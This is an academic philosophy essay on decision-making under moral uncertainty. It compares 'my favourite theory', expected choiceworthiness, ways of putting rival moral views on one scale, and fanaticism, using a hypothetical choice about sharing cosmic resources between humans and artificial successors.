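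Gustafsson has since rejected the rule he helped to defend. His argument in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) concerns people who expect their moral opinions to change, and it is easy to adapt to the running case. Suppose a person has 50 per cent credence in each view and is about to hear a new argument. She knows it will raise her credence in one of the views to 60 per cent, but she doesn't know which. Under my favourite theory, she will choose Keep if the argument supports the human-centred view and Replace if it supports the species-neutral view.

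Given her credences, if the human-centred view is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that the argument will support it. On that view, her plan has a 60 per cent chance of scoring 1 and a 40 per cent chance of scoring 0, so its expected score is 0.6. By the same reasoning, its expected score is also 0.6 on the species-neutral view. If she chose Share whatever the argument turned out to be, she would score 0.91 on the human-centred view and almost 1 on the species-neutral view. So she knows in advance that following my favourite theory will lead her to a worse plan on both views she believes possible. This conclusion doesn't require comparing stakes across views, because each step compares two plans on a single view.

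In Gustafsson's example, each choice is between a safe option worth 4 on both views and a risky option worth 5 on the view that has just become more credible and 1 on the other. If the news shifts the person's credence in that view from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, always taking the risky option is worth 3 + 4ε on each view, which is less than 4 when ε is below 1/4. The "my favourite option" rule leads to the same bad plan. So does any rule that ignores how the stakes compare across views, because with only two options such a rule can depend only on which view is more credible.

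A defender could say that the person should make the best plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore good moral arguments she heard later, and that it is hard to see why her earlier opinion should override her later one. His objection seems right, and it matters here because a civilisation able to build its own successors would presumably keep arguing about ethics.

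### Taking stakes into account

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe the objection that "my favourite theory", the rule of following the view one finds likeliest, ignores stakes. Suppose someone has 51 per cent credence in a view on which one option is slightly better than another, and 49 per cent in a view on which it is enormously worse. Under this rule, she should still choose that option.

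*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) describes a case that is closer to the choice between Replace, Share and Keep. Like the case from Sung, it involves a human, a chimpanzee and one vial of a drug, but here the human is worse off sharing the drug than getting all of it. If Susan, the doctor, gives the whole vial to Anne, the human, Anne will live with a disability at a welfare level of 50. If Susan gives it all to Charlotte, the chimpanzee, Charlotte will recover completely, at a level of 100. If she splits it, each will live at a level of 49. A patient who gets nothing dies. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

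| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan is certain that it is wrong. Under both favourite rules, she must therefore give the whole vial to one patient or the other. Yet splitting is the only choice that doesn't risk letting a patient die for almost no benefit. Share likewise comes second on both the human-centred and the species-neutral view. Neither favourite rule can select it while those are the only two views, however close it comes to first.

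MEC can. Written as a formula, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is:

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + … + Cₙ × CWₙ(A)

Here Cᵢ is a person's credence in view i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view. The last column of Susan's table shows the totals for her three options, and splitting the drug has the highest. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) automated a version of this sum to combine three language models that they had trained on examples of utilitarian, duty-based and virtue ethics. They gave the three equal weight because a survey had found that about a third of philosophers supported each approach. Someone could similarly use a survey to help her set p, but she would still need to know how the stakes compare.

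In Kira's case Newberry and Ord think MEC would plausibly favour the curry, though they don't give enough numbers to settle it. The linguine beats the curry by Kira's extra enjoyment on two views, which have 70 per cent of her credence between them. The two dishes are equal under the pork ban. On the remaining view, with 10 per cent, the linguine is worse because of the harm to the clams. Her extra enjoyment counts on that view too, so MEC favours the curry over the linguine if the harm is more than eight times as large as the extra enjoyment. A view with only a tenth of her credence can therefore decide the choice if its stakes are large enough, which makes some people suspicious of MEC when the credence is tiny and the stakes are vast.

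Splitting a view doesn't change the result. If Kira divides her 40 per cent between two versions of the human-only view that score the dishes identically, the two new terms add up to the old one.

### The argument from expected utility theory

Susan's case supports making some trade-off between credence and stakes, but it doesn't show that the trade-off should be a weighted average. MacAskill and colleagues appeal to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty about facts, to support the weighted average. In this theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. People use this method whether they are unsure about biology or anything else, and it would be arbitrary to use a different one for moral claims alone.

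MacAskill and colleagues argue that one can assign probabilities to basic moral principles even if each is either necessarily true or necessarily false and so, unlike a coin toss, involves no chance. They point out that the thousandth decimal digit of π is also fixed by necessity, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. They admit that standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so it would have to change to allow for this kind of doubt, and they leave that problem for another time.

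They also describe Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat an animal if it is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences would make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different methods, she might need to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could choose her lunch, which seems bizarre. Many people would be similarly unable to say how much of their doubt about artificial successors is about machines and how much is about morality.

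This argument won't persuade Harman, who deliberately treats moral and factual doubt differently. It works better against defenders of "my favourite theory", the view that one should act on the moral theory one thinks likeliest. They already accept that a person's moral credences matter, so they have to explain why only the largest one should.

A person who thinks expected utility theory gives too little weight to risk can keep that opinion. MacAskill and colleagues are open to giving bad outcomes extra weight, provided this applies to both moral and factual doubt. If the stakes are equal on both views, this would make Share more attractive in the running case, because every other option scores near 0 on at least one view.

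### The three options under MEC

The scores for Replace, Share and Keep run from 0 to 1 on each view. To put them on one scale, we multiply the species-neutral scores by the stakes ratio k:

EC(A) = p × h(A) + (1 − p) × k × n(A)

where h(A) is the human-centred score and n(A) the species-neutral score. Suppose first that k is 1, so the gap between best and worst is the same size on both views.

| Option | Expected choiceworthiness | With k = 1 | k = 1, p = 0.2 | k = 1, p = 0.5 | k = 1, p = 0.95 |
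|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | (1 − p)k | 1 − p | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Share | (10/11)p + (1 − p)k(1 − 10⁻⁹) | about 1 − p/11 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Keep | p | p | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Share beats Keep when 1 − p/11 > p, so when p is below 11/12, or about 0.92. It beats Replace when (10/11)p > (1 − p)/1,000,000,000, so when p is above roughly one in a billion. A person should therefore choose Share unless she is more than about 92 per cent sure of the human-centred view or almost completely sure that it is false.

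Under My Favourite Theory, a person whose credence in the human-centred view fell from 51 to 49 per cent would switch from keeping 20 billion galaxies for humans to ending humanity. Under MEC with k at 1, she would choose Share at both credences. This is reassuring because nobody can measure their credence in a moral view to within two percentage points.

Now let k vary. A larger k helps Share against Keep, because the species-neutral view has more to gain from Share. It also helps Replace against Share, but very slowly, because Share costs the species-neutral view only a billionth of what it has at stake. Share beats Replace only if

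(10/11)p > (1 − p) × k × 10⁻⁹,

and it beats Keep only if (1 − p)k is greater than about p/11. For a given p, this gives a range of stakes ratios within which Share is best:

| Credence in the human-centred view (p) | Keep is best if k is below | Replace is best if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 9.1 × 10⁸ |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 8.2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.99 | 9 | 9.0 × 10¹⁰ |

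At any p, the top of the range is about ten billion times the bottom. Some ways of putting the two views on one scale produce stakes ratios of around a billion, because value grows with every galaxy on one view and hardly grows after the first few hundred on the other.

### When MEC rejects compromise

These wide ranges come from the ceiling view, on which humans get 10/11 of the value from a billionth of the resources, rather than from any preference for compromise in MEC itself. If the human-centred view is linear, Share scores 10⁻⁹ on it, and its expected choiceworthiness is a billionth of the way from Replace's to Keep's, so it can't beat both. In that case, with k at 1, MEC recommends Keep if p is above one half and Replace if it is below, as my favourite theory does.

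If a person divides her human-centred credence between several views, the limit on p below which Share beats Keep falls between the limits those views give separately. With the division used earlier between the ceiling view, the linear view and the constraint, Share averages about 0.75. If k is 1 for each view, Share beats Keep only when p is below about 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the ceiling view alone. At a p of 0.85, the choice between Share and Keep therefore depends on which human-centred views she finds plausible.

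The result also depends on which options are available. Share might not be, for example, if nobody could guarantee that the successors would leave humans their 20 galaxies. The choice is then between Keep, worth p, and Replace, worth (1 − p)k, so Replace is worth more whenever (1 − p)k is greater than p.

MacAskill and colleagues reason in much the same way about charity, using Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give away much of their income. Saving a child's life through an effective charity costs about $3,200. They think it would be wrong to refuse to pay $3,200 even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. This implies that the stakes are at least ten times as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong, so a credence of 0.1 in his argument is enough to make giving the better choice. They are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance, and suggest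 that someone with less than 1 per cent credence in Singer's conclusion may therefore be right to spend the money on herself.

Errors about the stakes also become more serious when Share is unavailable. Suppose someone has 99.5 per cent credence in the human-centred ceiling view. She first puts k at 1,000, then cuts it to 100 because the successors may not be conscious. If Share is available, she should choose it at either figure. If it isn't, she should choose Replace when k is above 199 and Keep when it is below, so the correction changes her choice from Replace to Keep. Someone with 90 per cent credence in the human-centred view should choose Replace at both figures, although she would choose Share if she could.

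## Putting the two views on one scale

Neither moral view supplies k, the stakes ratio that MEC requires. Each view's scores only show how the options compare with one another on that view. The human-centred score of 10/11 for Share means that Share is exactly as good, on that view, as a gamble with a 10/11 chance of Keep and a 1/11 chance of Replace. If we multiplied all the human-centred scores by a thousand, that would still be true, and anyone who held the view would make the same choices. But averaging those scores with the species-neutral ones would give a very different result.

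Pain ratings raise a similar problem. If two patients each rate a broken wrist at 7 out of 10, the ratings don't show whether one of them is suffering more. Philosophers use the term "intertheoretic comparison" for a claim about how large a difference in value on one moral view is compared with a difference on another. A person needs such a comparison to set k. She can give both views' scores the same spread or look for something that has the same value on both.

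### Giving both views the same spread

The simplest rule is to make the gap between the best and worst options equal on every view. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind for the options available in a given choice. In the running case, the scores already go from 0 to 1 on both views, so k is 1. Share is then best unless a person is more than about 92 per cent confident in the human-centred view.

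The range depends only on the best and worst options, whereas variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, depends on every option. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that a main argument for equalising variance is that no view then has higher stakes in general than another.

In the running case, the human-centred scores are 0, 10/11 and 1. Their variance is about 0.204, so their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 0.452. The species-neutral scores are 1, almost exactly 1, and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.471. To make the two spreads equal, we multiply the species-neutral scores by k = 0.452/0.471, or about 0.96. This lowers the credence above which Keep beats Share only slightly, from 91.7 to 91.3 per cent.

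The two rules agree so closely only because the case has these three options. Suppose someone instead measures the variance over every possible division of the galaxies, with all human shares from none to everything equally likely. The species-neutral scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.29. But almost all of these divisions give humans far more than a few hundred galaxies, so almost all human-centred scores are very close to 1, and their standard deviation is only about 0.00001. k has to fall to about 0.000035 for the spreads to match.

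With k that low, Share beats Keep only if her credence in the human-centred view is below about 0.04 per cent. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of the species-neutral view should therefore keep all 20 billion galaxies for humans. The threshold is this low because nearly every division is almost perfect on the human-centred view, so its scores vary little. Stretching them until they vary as much as the species-neutral scores also stretches the difference between Share and Keep.

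Anyone who equalises variance therefore has to decide which outcomes to include and what probability to give each. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend using one fixed distribution of outcomes for all decisions, because a scale that depends on the options available each time can lead to recommendations that go round in a circle. Someone still has to choose that distribution, and the even spread of shares shows how much the choice can matter.

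### Options that nobody would choose

Equalising the spread over the available options also lets an obviously terrible option affect the choice between good ones. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and has four applications:

- a1 would give cash to poor communities.
- a2 would hand out leaflets promoting veganism.
- a3 would try to eradicate a disease locally. The disease mostly affects humans but also harms some animals.
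- a4 would research migraine by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly chosen chemicals.

Abdullah is unsure whether to accept a form of utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures or one that counts only humans. Suppose he gives the two views equal credence, rescales each view's scores to run from 0 to 1, and averages the scores.

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism | Average if nobody submits a4 | Average with a4 |
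|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 (cash) | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| a2 (leaflets) | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a3 (disease) | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| a4 (rats) | −50 | 0 | | 0 |

Without a4, the all-species scores run from 10 to 20, so the five points between a1 and a3 are half of the range, which is enough to make a3 the best choice. With a4, the scores run from −50 to 20, and the same five points are a fourteenth of the range. The humans-only range hasn't changed, so the one point by which a1 beats a3 on that view now outweighs the five, and Abdullah should fund a1. Yet he would never have funded a4, since a1 and a3 are better on both views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think he should choose between the other three as he would have if nobody had submitted a4.

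The running case has the same weakness. Suppose humans are 1 per cent as good as successors at turning resources into welfare, and someone adds a fourth option, filling every galaxy with beings whose lives are as bad as the successors' lives would be good. On the human-centred view this is no worse than Replace, because humanity is gone either way. On the species-neutral view it roughly doubles the range, so the difference between Replace and Keep is only about half of the new range, and k falls from 1 to about 0.5. A person with 90 per cent credence in the human-centred view should choose Share when k is 1 and Keep when k is 0.5. Her decision would then depend on whether the list of options included one that nobody wanted.

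Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that aren't dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every view and better on at least one. This removes a4 and the galaxies of suffering. The method works very well when there are only two views and a person equalises their ranges, because the range on each view is then the gap between that view's favourite option and the other view's favourite. A new option can therefore change the scale only if it becomes the best on one of the views.

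The problem also comes up when people compare real projects. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* warns that small changes to the set of projects being compared can radically alter the results.

### Finding something both views value equally

Happy human lives are good on both views, which suggests a different way to set the scale. A person could assume that the early part of humanity's future has the same value on both views, and that the views differ only about what comes later and who else counts.

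On the human-centred curve, the first 10⁻¹⁰ of resources, or two galaxies, is worth 0.5. On the species-neutral view, two galaxies of humans are worth 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what successors could achieve with everything, again assuming that humans use resources 1 per cent as well. If these two amounts are the same, then

k = 0.5/(0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 5 × 10¹¹.

(Strictly, k is 1 per cent lower, because the worst option on the species-neutral view is Keep and not an empty universe.)

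At even credence, Replace is now clearly best, since Share is best only while k is below about 9 × 10⁸. Leaving humans 20 galaxies would give up only a billionth of the species-neutral range, but that range is now 5 × 10¹¹ times the human-centred range, so the loss would be 500 times the whole human-centred range. Share would beat Replace only for someone with more than about 99.8 per cent credence in the human-centred view.

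This comparison has two steps, and the first is much easier to accept. It compares the species-neutral view with the linear human-centred view, which counts only human welfare. It is natural to give a human life the same value on both, because someone who comes to believe that successors matter too needn't think that humans matter any less. The difference between Replace and Keep is then 99 times as large on the species-neutral view as on the human-centred one, because successors would do a hundred times as well with the same resources.

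The second step compares the linear human-centred view with the ceiling view, and assumes that the first two galaxies are worth the same on both. This multiplies the ratio by another 5 billion. The second step is easier to doubt than the first. Humans matter on both views, but the part of the human future that has the same value on both could be a different one, such as all 20 billion galaxies of humans taken together. In that case, the first two galaxies are worth vastly more on the ceiling view than on the linear one, and k is only 99. A person with even credence should then choose Share.

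To decide between these assumptions, she has to ask why the value of human life levels off on the ceiling view. If each additional galaxy of people adds less value because so many people already exist, it makes sense to match the two views where few people exist. But she may think the first few galaxies matter because they keep humanity in existence, which has value beyond the sum of the lives lived there.

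In that case, the figure of 5 × 10¹¹ is too high. Suppose that humanity's survival, together with the lives in its first two galaxies, is worth M times as much as those lives alone. The species-neutral view counts only the lives, so k falls to 5 × 10¹¹/M. At even credence, Share beats Replace only if M is more than about 550. An M that large implies that halving the welfare of everyone in both galaxies would be less than a thousandth as bad as losing humanity. That is hard to believe, but someone who values humanity as she values a great painting might believe it, since she wouldn't measure the painting's worth by how much its visitors enjoyed themselves. For k to fall to 1, M would have to be 500 billion.

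The assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | k | Best option at p = 0.5 | Best option at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance over all possible divisions | 0.000035 | Keep | Keep |
| Equal variance over the three options | 0.96 | Share | Keep |
| Equal range over the three options | 1 | Share | Keep |
| A fully settled human future has equal value on both views | 99 | Share | Share |
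| The first two galaxies of humans have equal value on both views | 5 × 10¹¹ | Replace | Replace |

Under the last assumption, even someone who is 99 per cent sure that humanity's survival is what makes the future good should choose to end humanity. She may reasonably take this as evidence that she has put the views on the wrong scale, although she could also conclude that MEC gives too much weight to enormous stakes.

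### The two-envelopes problem

The problem with using the value of a human life as the common unit becomes clear when someone uses a successor's life instead. Suppose a person gives even odds to a successor's life being worth 0.01 or 10 human lives.

| Unit | What she is valuing | On the first view | On the second view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human life | A successor's life | 0.01 | 10 | about 5 |
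| One successor's life | A human life | 100 | 0.1 | about 50 |

If she measures value in human lives, a successor is worth about five humans on average, so she should save a successor over a human. If she measures it in successors' lives, a human is worth about 50 successors on average, so she should save the human. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, but changing the unit multiplies all the values on the first view by 100 and divides all those on the second by 10, which gives the first view a thousand times more weight relative to the second than before.

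The name comes from an old puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. Someone picks an envelope and reasons that the other contains either half as much or double, which averages 1.25 times as much, so she should switch. After switching, she could reason the same way and switch back.

Brian Tomasik applies the puzzle to animals in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. Two elephants and a human are about to be in pain, and someone can spare either the human or both elephants. She gives even odds to two views: that all three count equally, and that they count in proportion to their number of neurons, which makes an elephant count a quarter as much as a human. (Tomasik keeps this outdated neuron count for the sake of the example.) If she takes the human's pain as the unit, sparing the elephants is worth either 2 or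 1/2, which averages 1.25, so she should spare the elephants. If she takes the elephants' pain as the unit, sparing the human is worth either 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so she should spare the human.

#### Doubt about facts and doubt about morals

Tomasik thinks the problem can be solved when the doubt is about facts. Suppose someone is sure that all that matters is how strongly certain pleasure centres in the brain fire. She has measured this in a human and calls the result 1. She hasn't studied elephants as closely, and thinks two happy elephants are equally likely to total 1/2 or 2. Creating the elephants instead of the human would therefore either lose half a unit or gain a whole one, with equal probability, so she should create the elephants. If she used the elephants' pleasure as the unit instead, the unit would be four times as large in one case as in the other, and she would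 wrongly count the smaller loss as twice the size of the larger gain.

When the doubt is moral, no measurement fixes the unit. Tomasik points out that we could multiply all the values on the brain-size view by a thousand without changing what anyone who held it would do. Creating the human would then score 500.5 on average and creating the elephants 251. He concludes that nobody should average the moral weights of different creatures without remembering that the average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For example, someone who thinks it equally likely that a chicken matters two-thirds or a tenth as much as a human can't just conclude that it matters 0.38 times as much.

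Equal range would avoid the contradiction, because the result doesn't depend on the original units. In the elephant case, it makes sparing the human and sparing the elephants equally good. But Tomasik doesn't accept it as a general rule. If someone is unsure whether only her own welfare matters or the welfare of every animal on Earth does, equal range will probably favour selfishness, because she can change her own welfare by a much larger share of its possible range than she can the welfare of all animals. Tomasik prefers to imagine factions in his mind that bargain over how to divide his resources, which needs no common scale.

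A geometric mean would also remove the contradiction. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so it is about 0.32 for 0.01 and 10, and about 3.2 for 100 and 0.1. These results are consistent, since if a successor is worth 0.32 humans, a human is worth about 3.2 successors. But if a successor's life is worth nothing on one view, the geometric mean is zero however much it is worth on the other. A person with even a tiny credence in the view that only humans count would then have to ignore successors entirely.

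#### Choosing the human life as the unit

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has had to choose between several "worldviews" when dividing its money. One counts only humans and another also counts animals. In 2018, Holden Karnofsky, writing for the organisation, compared two ways of putting these views on one scale. One way uses an improved human life as the unit. An improved chicken life is then worth perhaps 1 per cent as much on the animal-inclusive view and nothing on the human-centred one. If the two views are equally likely to be right, the average is 0.5 per cent, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens is worse.

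If the unit is an improved chicken life, an improved human life is worth 100 on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical amount on the human-centred one. Even a 10 per cent credence in the human-centred view then affects the decision almost as much as certainty would. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive because he thought it seemed right that more is at stake if animals matter too. But he thought the lack of a clear principle for choosing between the methods should make people hesitate.

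One good argument for using the human unit is that people know pain and happiness from their own experience. A toothache would matter just as much to them if biologists found that the brain had fewer neurons than everyone thought. Doubt about a chicken or an artificial mind is then mostly doubt about how much it has of something people already know. That is a question of fact, so Tomasik's solution applies.

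Intelligent aliens could make the same argument from their own experience and would arrive at a different unit. People also have more than one kind of experience to start from. Someone who is unsure whether a certain pain matters half as much or twice as much as an unfulfilled wish has a two-envelopes problem within a single human life. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that people can use the human unit if they think a human life has much the same value whichever moral theory is right. It adds that many people don't think so, and recommends that they write out in full what each theory implies.

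The argument is also weaker for the choice between Replace and Keep than for chickens. In the running case, we stipulate that the successors are conscious and live well, so the only doubt left is whether their happiness counts as much as ours.

Suppose the human-centred view is the milder one, which counts successors' welfare but gives human welfare 1,000 times as much weight. Humans still use resources 1 per cent as well as successors. If a unit of human welfare has the same value on both views, k is 110, and at even credence Replace is best. If a unit of successors' welfare has the same value on both, k is 0.11, and Keep is best. Share is never best here, because value is linear on both views. A person might be wondering whether successors matter less than she had thought, which supports using the human unit, or whether humans have some special worth that makes them matter more, which supports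 using the successors' unit. Anyone drawn to the human-centred view by Frick's argument probably has the second doubt, which favours Keep.

She cannot avoid choosing a unit by averaging over the values of k that she finds plausible, because the result depends on the unit she uses. Suppose she gives even odds to k being 1 and k being 5 × 10¹¹. The average of k is 2.5 × 10¹¹, which favours Replace if she has equal credence in the two views. If she instead measures the human-centred stakes in species-neutral units, she has to average 1/k. That average is almost exactly 0.5, which corresponds to a k of 2 and favours Share.

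### Comparing limited and unlimited value

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the choice of scale matters when some views put an upper limit on value and others don't. They take three utilitarian views and give each a credence of one third. On the first, value has no upper or lower limit. On the second, it has both. On the third, it has an upper limit but no lower one. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. Common-sense utopia, as before, is confined to our solar system.

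| Outcome | No limits | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

On this scale, the average value of common-sense utopia is about 0.53, so it is as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. But anyone who sets the gap between extinction and the best future to 1 on every view has already assumed that this gap matters equally on all three. They could instead equalise the gap between the worst and best futures, the gap between the worst future and extinction, or the variance.

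She could also compare the views in pairs. Additional suffering seems equally bad on the first and third views, since neither limits how bad suffering can be. The second and third views agree about every choice between good futures, so the gap between extinction and the best future seems equally large on both. She can then join the two comparisons to put all three views on one scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test these methods on a choice between two policies:

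| Policy | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Different methods support different policies. If we set the gap between extinction and the best future equal on every view, the safe policy is much better, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. Using the figures in the first table, with the near-best future as the best and the dystopia as the worst, the safe policy averages about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. The ambitious policy's average is so low almost entirely because a 10 per cent chance of dystopia lowers its score by 1,000 points on the third view.

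On the pairwise scale, the ambitious policy is much better. To make the worst future equally bad on the first and third views, we multiply every value on the first view by 10,000. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the first view and 1 on the other two. The safe policy averages about 167 and the ambitious one about 1,667. When Moorhouse and MacAskill equalised variance instead, the safe policy scored slightly higher.

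They reject the methods that equalise the gap between two particular outcomes, such as extinction and the best future, across the views, because the result depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times as large as they had thought. This would have made the best feasible future vastly better on the unlimited view, but someone using one of these methods would have had to keep the gap the same size. For decisions whose effects hadn't changed, she would have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its earlier weight. It is absurd that a view on which more resources are always better should lose nearly all its influence because there turn out to be more resources.

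This also counts against using equal range in the running case. Equal range sets k at 1 whether people are dividing 20 galaxies or 20 billion. If the first two galaxies of humans are worth the same on both views, k is roughly 500 for 20 galaxies and 5 × 10¹¹ for 20 billion. It seems more sensible for k to grow in this way, since on the species-neutral view there is more to lose when there is more to divide. The objection doesn't show that 5 × 10¹¹ is the right figure, because k also grows with the number of galaxies if humanity's survival is worth hundreds of times as much as the lives in them.

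Moorhouse and MacAskill consider variance and pairwise comparison the most plausible methods. With both, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unlimited view than on either limited view. They cautiously conclude that unlimited views should have more influence on choices between futures that are all better than extinction. They also mention a way to resist this conclusion. Someone who doesn't yet know what the universe is like might expect an unlimited view to matter most in universes that offer far more value than ours, perhaps an infinite amount. If she gave the view most of its influence in those universes, it would have very little in this one.

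### Whether the comparison makes sense

Some philosophers think there is nothing for any of these methods to measure. Greaves's *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* lists the problem of intertheoretic comparison first among the objections to MEC, and names James Hudson, Edward Gracely and John Broome among those who have discussed it. Gracely's 1996 paper was about the "noncomparability" of judgments made by different ethical theories. If he is right that they can't be compared, it makes no sense to ask whether ending humanity is worse on the human-centred view than keeping the successors out is on the species-neutral one. In that case k has no value, so MEC gives no answer.

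Gracely's response was to follow the most likely theory, which doesn't require a value for k. Brian Hedden also raises the problem of comparison, but he agrees with Harman and Weatherson that moral doubt doesn't affect what a person ought to do the way factual doubt does, so he has less need of a common scale. Neither response much helps someone who must choose between Replace, Share and Keep. Following the most likely theory ("My favourite theory") can lead her to a plan that she knows is worse on both views, and on Hedden's position she still has to act without knowing which view is right.

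Defenders of MEC can accept that a few pairs of views can't be compared, because MacAskill and Ord claim only that people should maximise expected choiceworthiness "when it is possible to do so". Other pairs seem easy to compare. Suppose Susan, the doctor with one vial of the drug, becomes convinced that chimpanzees count as much as humans. It would be very odd to say that Anne's death had become less bad, or that there was no answer to whether it had. If that comparison makes sense, the fact that we can multiply all the numbers on a view by a thousand doesn't show that such comparisons never make sense.

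The human-centred and species-neutral views are harder to compare than Susan's two views, because they differ about what makes humans valuable as well as about who counts. The linear version of the human-centred view is similar to Susan's case, since it counts the same kind of welfare but for fewer beings. The ceiling view is much less similar. A sceptic could reasonably accept the first step of the pairwise comparison, which gave a ratio of 99, and reject the second, which multiplied that ratio by 5 billion.

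Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe another sense in which the stakes can differ. A choice may matter more than most choices on one view and less than most on another, and a person can know this without comparing the views directly. For example, choosing between meat and vegetables might be trivial on one view and among the most serious choices of a person's life on another. But this doesn't help with the running case, because on both views, deciding whether humanity continues and who gets 20 billion galaxies would be among the most important choices anyone ever made.

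Bargaining between the views is appealing largely because it requires no common scale. Greaves warns that it still shares many of the problems of equal range and equal variance, in particular that the result depends on which options count as available.

A person who uses MEC may not need an exact comparison either. At even credence, Share is best for every k between about 0.09 and 900 million, so to choose it she only needs to be confident that the true ratio, or any reasonable one, lies in that range. But someone who accepts both steps of the pairwise comparison can't be confident of that, since 5 × 10¹¹ is about 550 times the upper limit.

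## When a small credence with enormous stakes decides

With k that high, the species-neutral view can settle the choice even for someone who hardly believes it. Suppose a person is 99.9 per cent sure of the human-centred view. By the MEC threshold, she should choose Keep if k is below about 91, Share if it is between that and about 9 × 10¹¹, and Replace if it is higher. At k = 5 × 10¹¹ she should choose Share, which leaves humans 20 galaxies. But that value of k assumes that humans use resources 1 per cent as well as successors do. If the true figure is 0.1 per cent, k is 5 × 10¹² and she should choose Replace. She would then end humanity, which she is almost certain is the worst option, to give 20 more galaxies to successors who would otherwise have nearly 20 billion.

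Fanaticism means letting a view decide because its stakes are enormous, even though one's credence in it is tiny. As Russell (2021) describes it in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, a fanatic would give up any good outcome for a minute chance of something sufficiently better, and would put up with any bad outcome to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently terrible disaster.

### Deferring to the view with more at stake

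Acting on a small chance because the stakes are high is sometimes ordinary prudence. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, point out that people lock their bikes even though the chance of a theft on any given day is probably below 5 per cent, because turning a key takes so little effort. MEC applies the same reasoning. If Replace and Keep are the only options, someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of the human-centred view gives it odds of 999 to 1, so she should choose Replace only if k is above 999.

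A rule of always deferring to the view with more at stake would be much worse than MEC, because it would ignore credence. It would also favour views that exaggerate the stakes. Greaves and Ord discuss "hysterical" versions of a moral theory, on which everything matters a million times more than on the ordinary version. They think it reasonable to have very low credence in such versions. But low credence stops these versions from dominating MEC only if it falls as fast as the stakes rise. For example, suppose that on one human-centred view everything matters ten billion times more than on the ordinary one. With k at 5 × 10¹², a credence of one in a million in this view is enough to make Share better than Replace, whatever the person's other credences.

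### Infinite and absolute priorities

If humanity's survival has infinite value on some human-centred view, then Share and Keep have infinite expected choiceworthiness at any credence in that view above zero, even one in a trillion. Replace then ranks below both, however large k is.

Share and Keep both preserve humanity, so the finite stakes can decide between them only if humans are exactly as safe under Share as under Keep. If there is even the slightest extra chance that the successors will break their promise, the person should choose Keep. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call this kind of preference "generalized infinity obsession", meaning that any increase in the probability of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any finite gain. They imagine a distant civilisation that is almost certain that infinite payoffs are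 impossible. It can build a utopia or research how to achieve an infinite payoff. If its people were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research and never stop.

An absolute priority doesn't have to decide everything when one has only a tiny credence in it. If someone would never trade humanity's survival for any amount of comfort, then survival matters infinitely more than comfort on her view, but this fixes only the ratio between the two. She can give comfort an ordinary finite value, which makes survival infinitely valuable, or she can give survival a finite value and treat comfort as infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Both descriptions fit the same priorities. On the second, losing humanity might be as bad as losing a billion galaxies of successors, and a tiny credence in the view no longer settles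 the decision. This is the two-envelopes problem again with an infinite ratio, and it gives her a good reason not to assume that "absolute" means "infinitely important by everyone else's standards".

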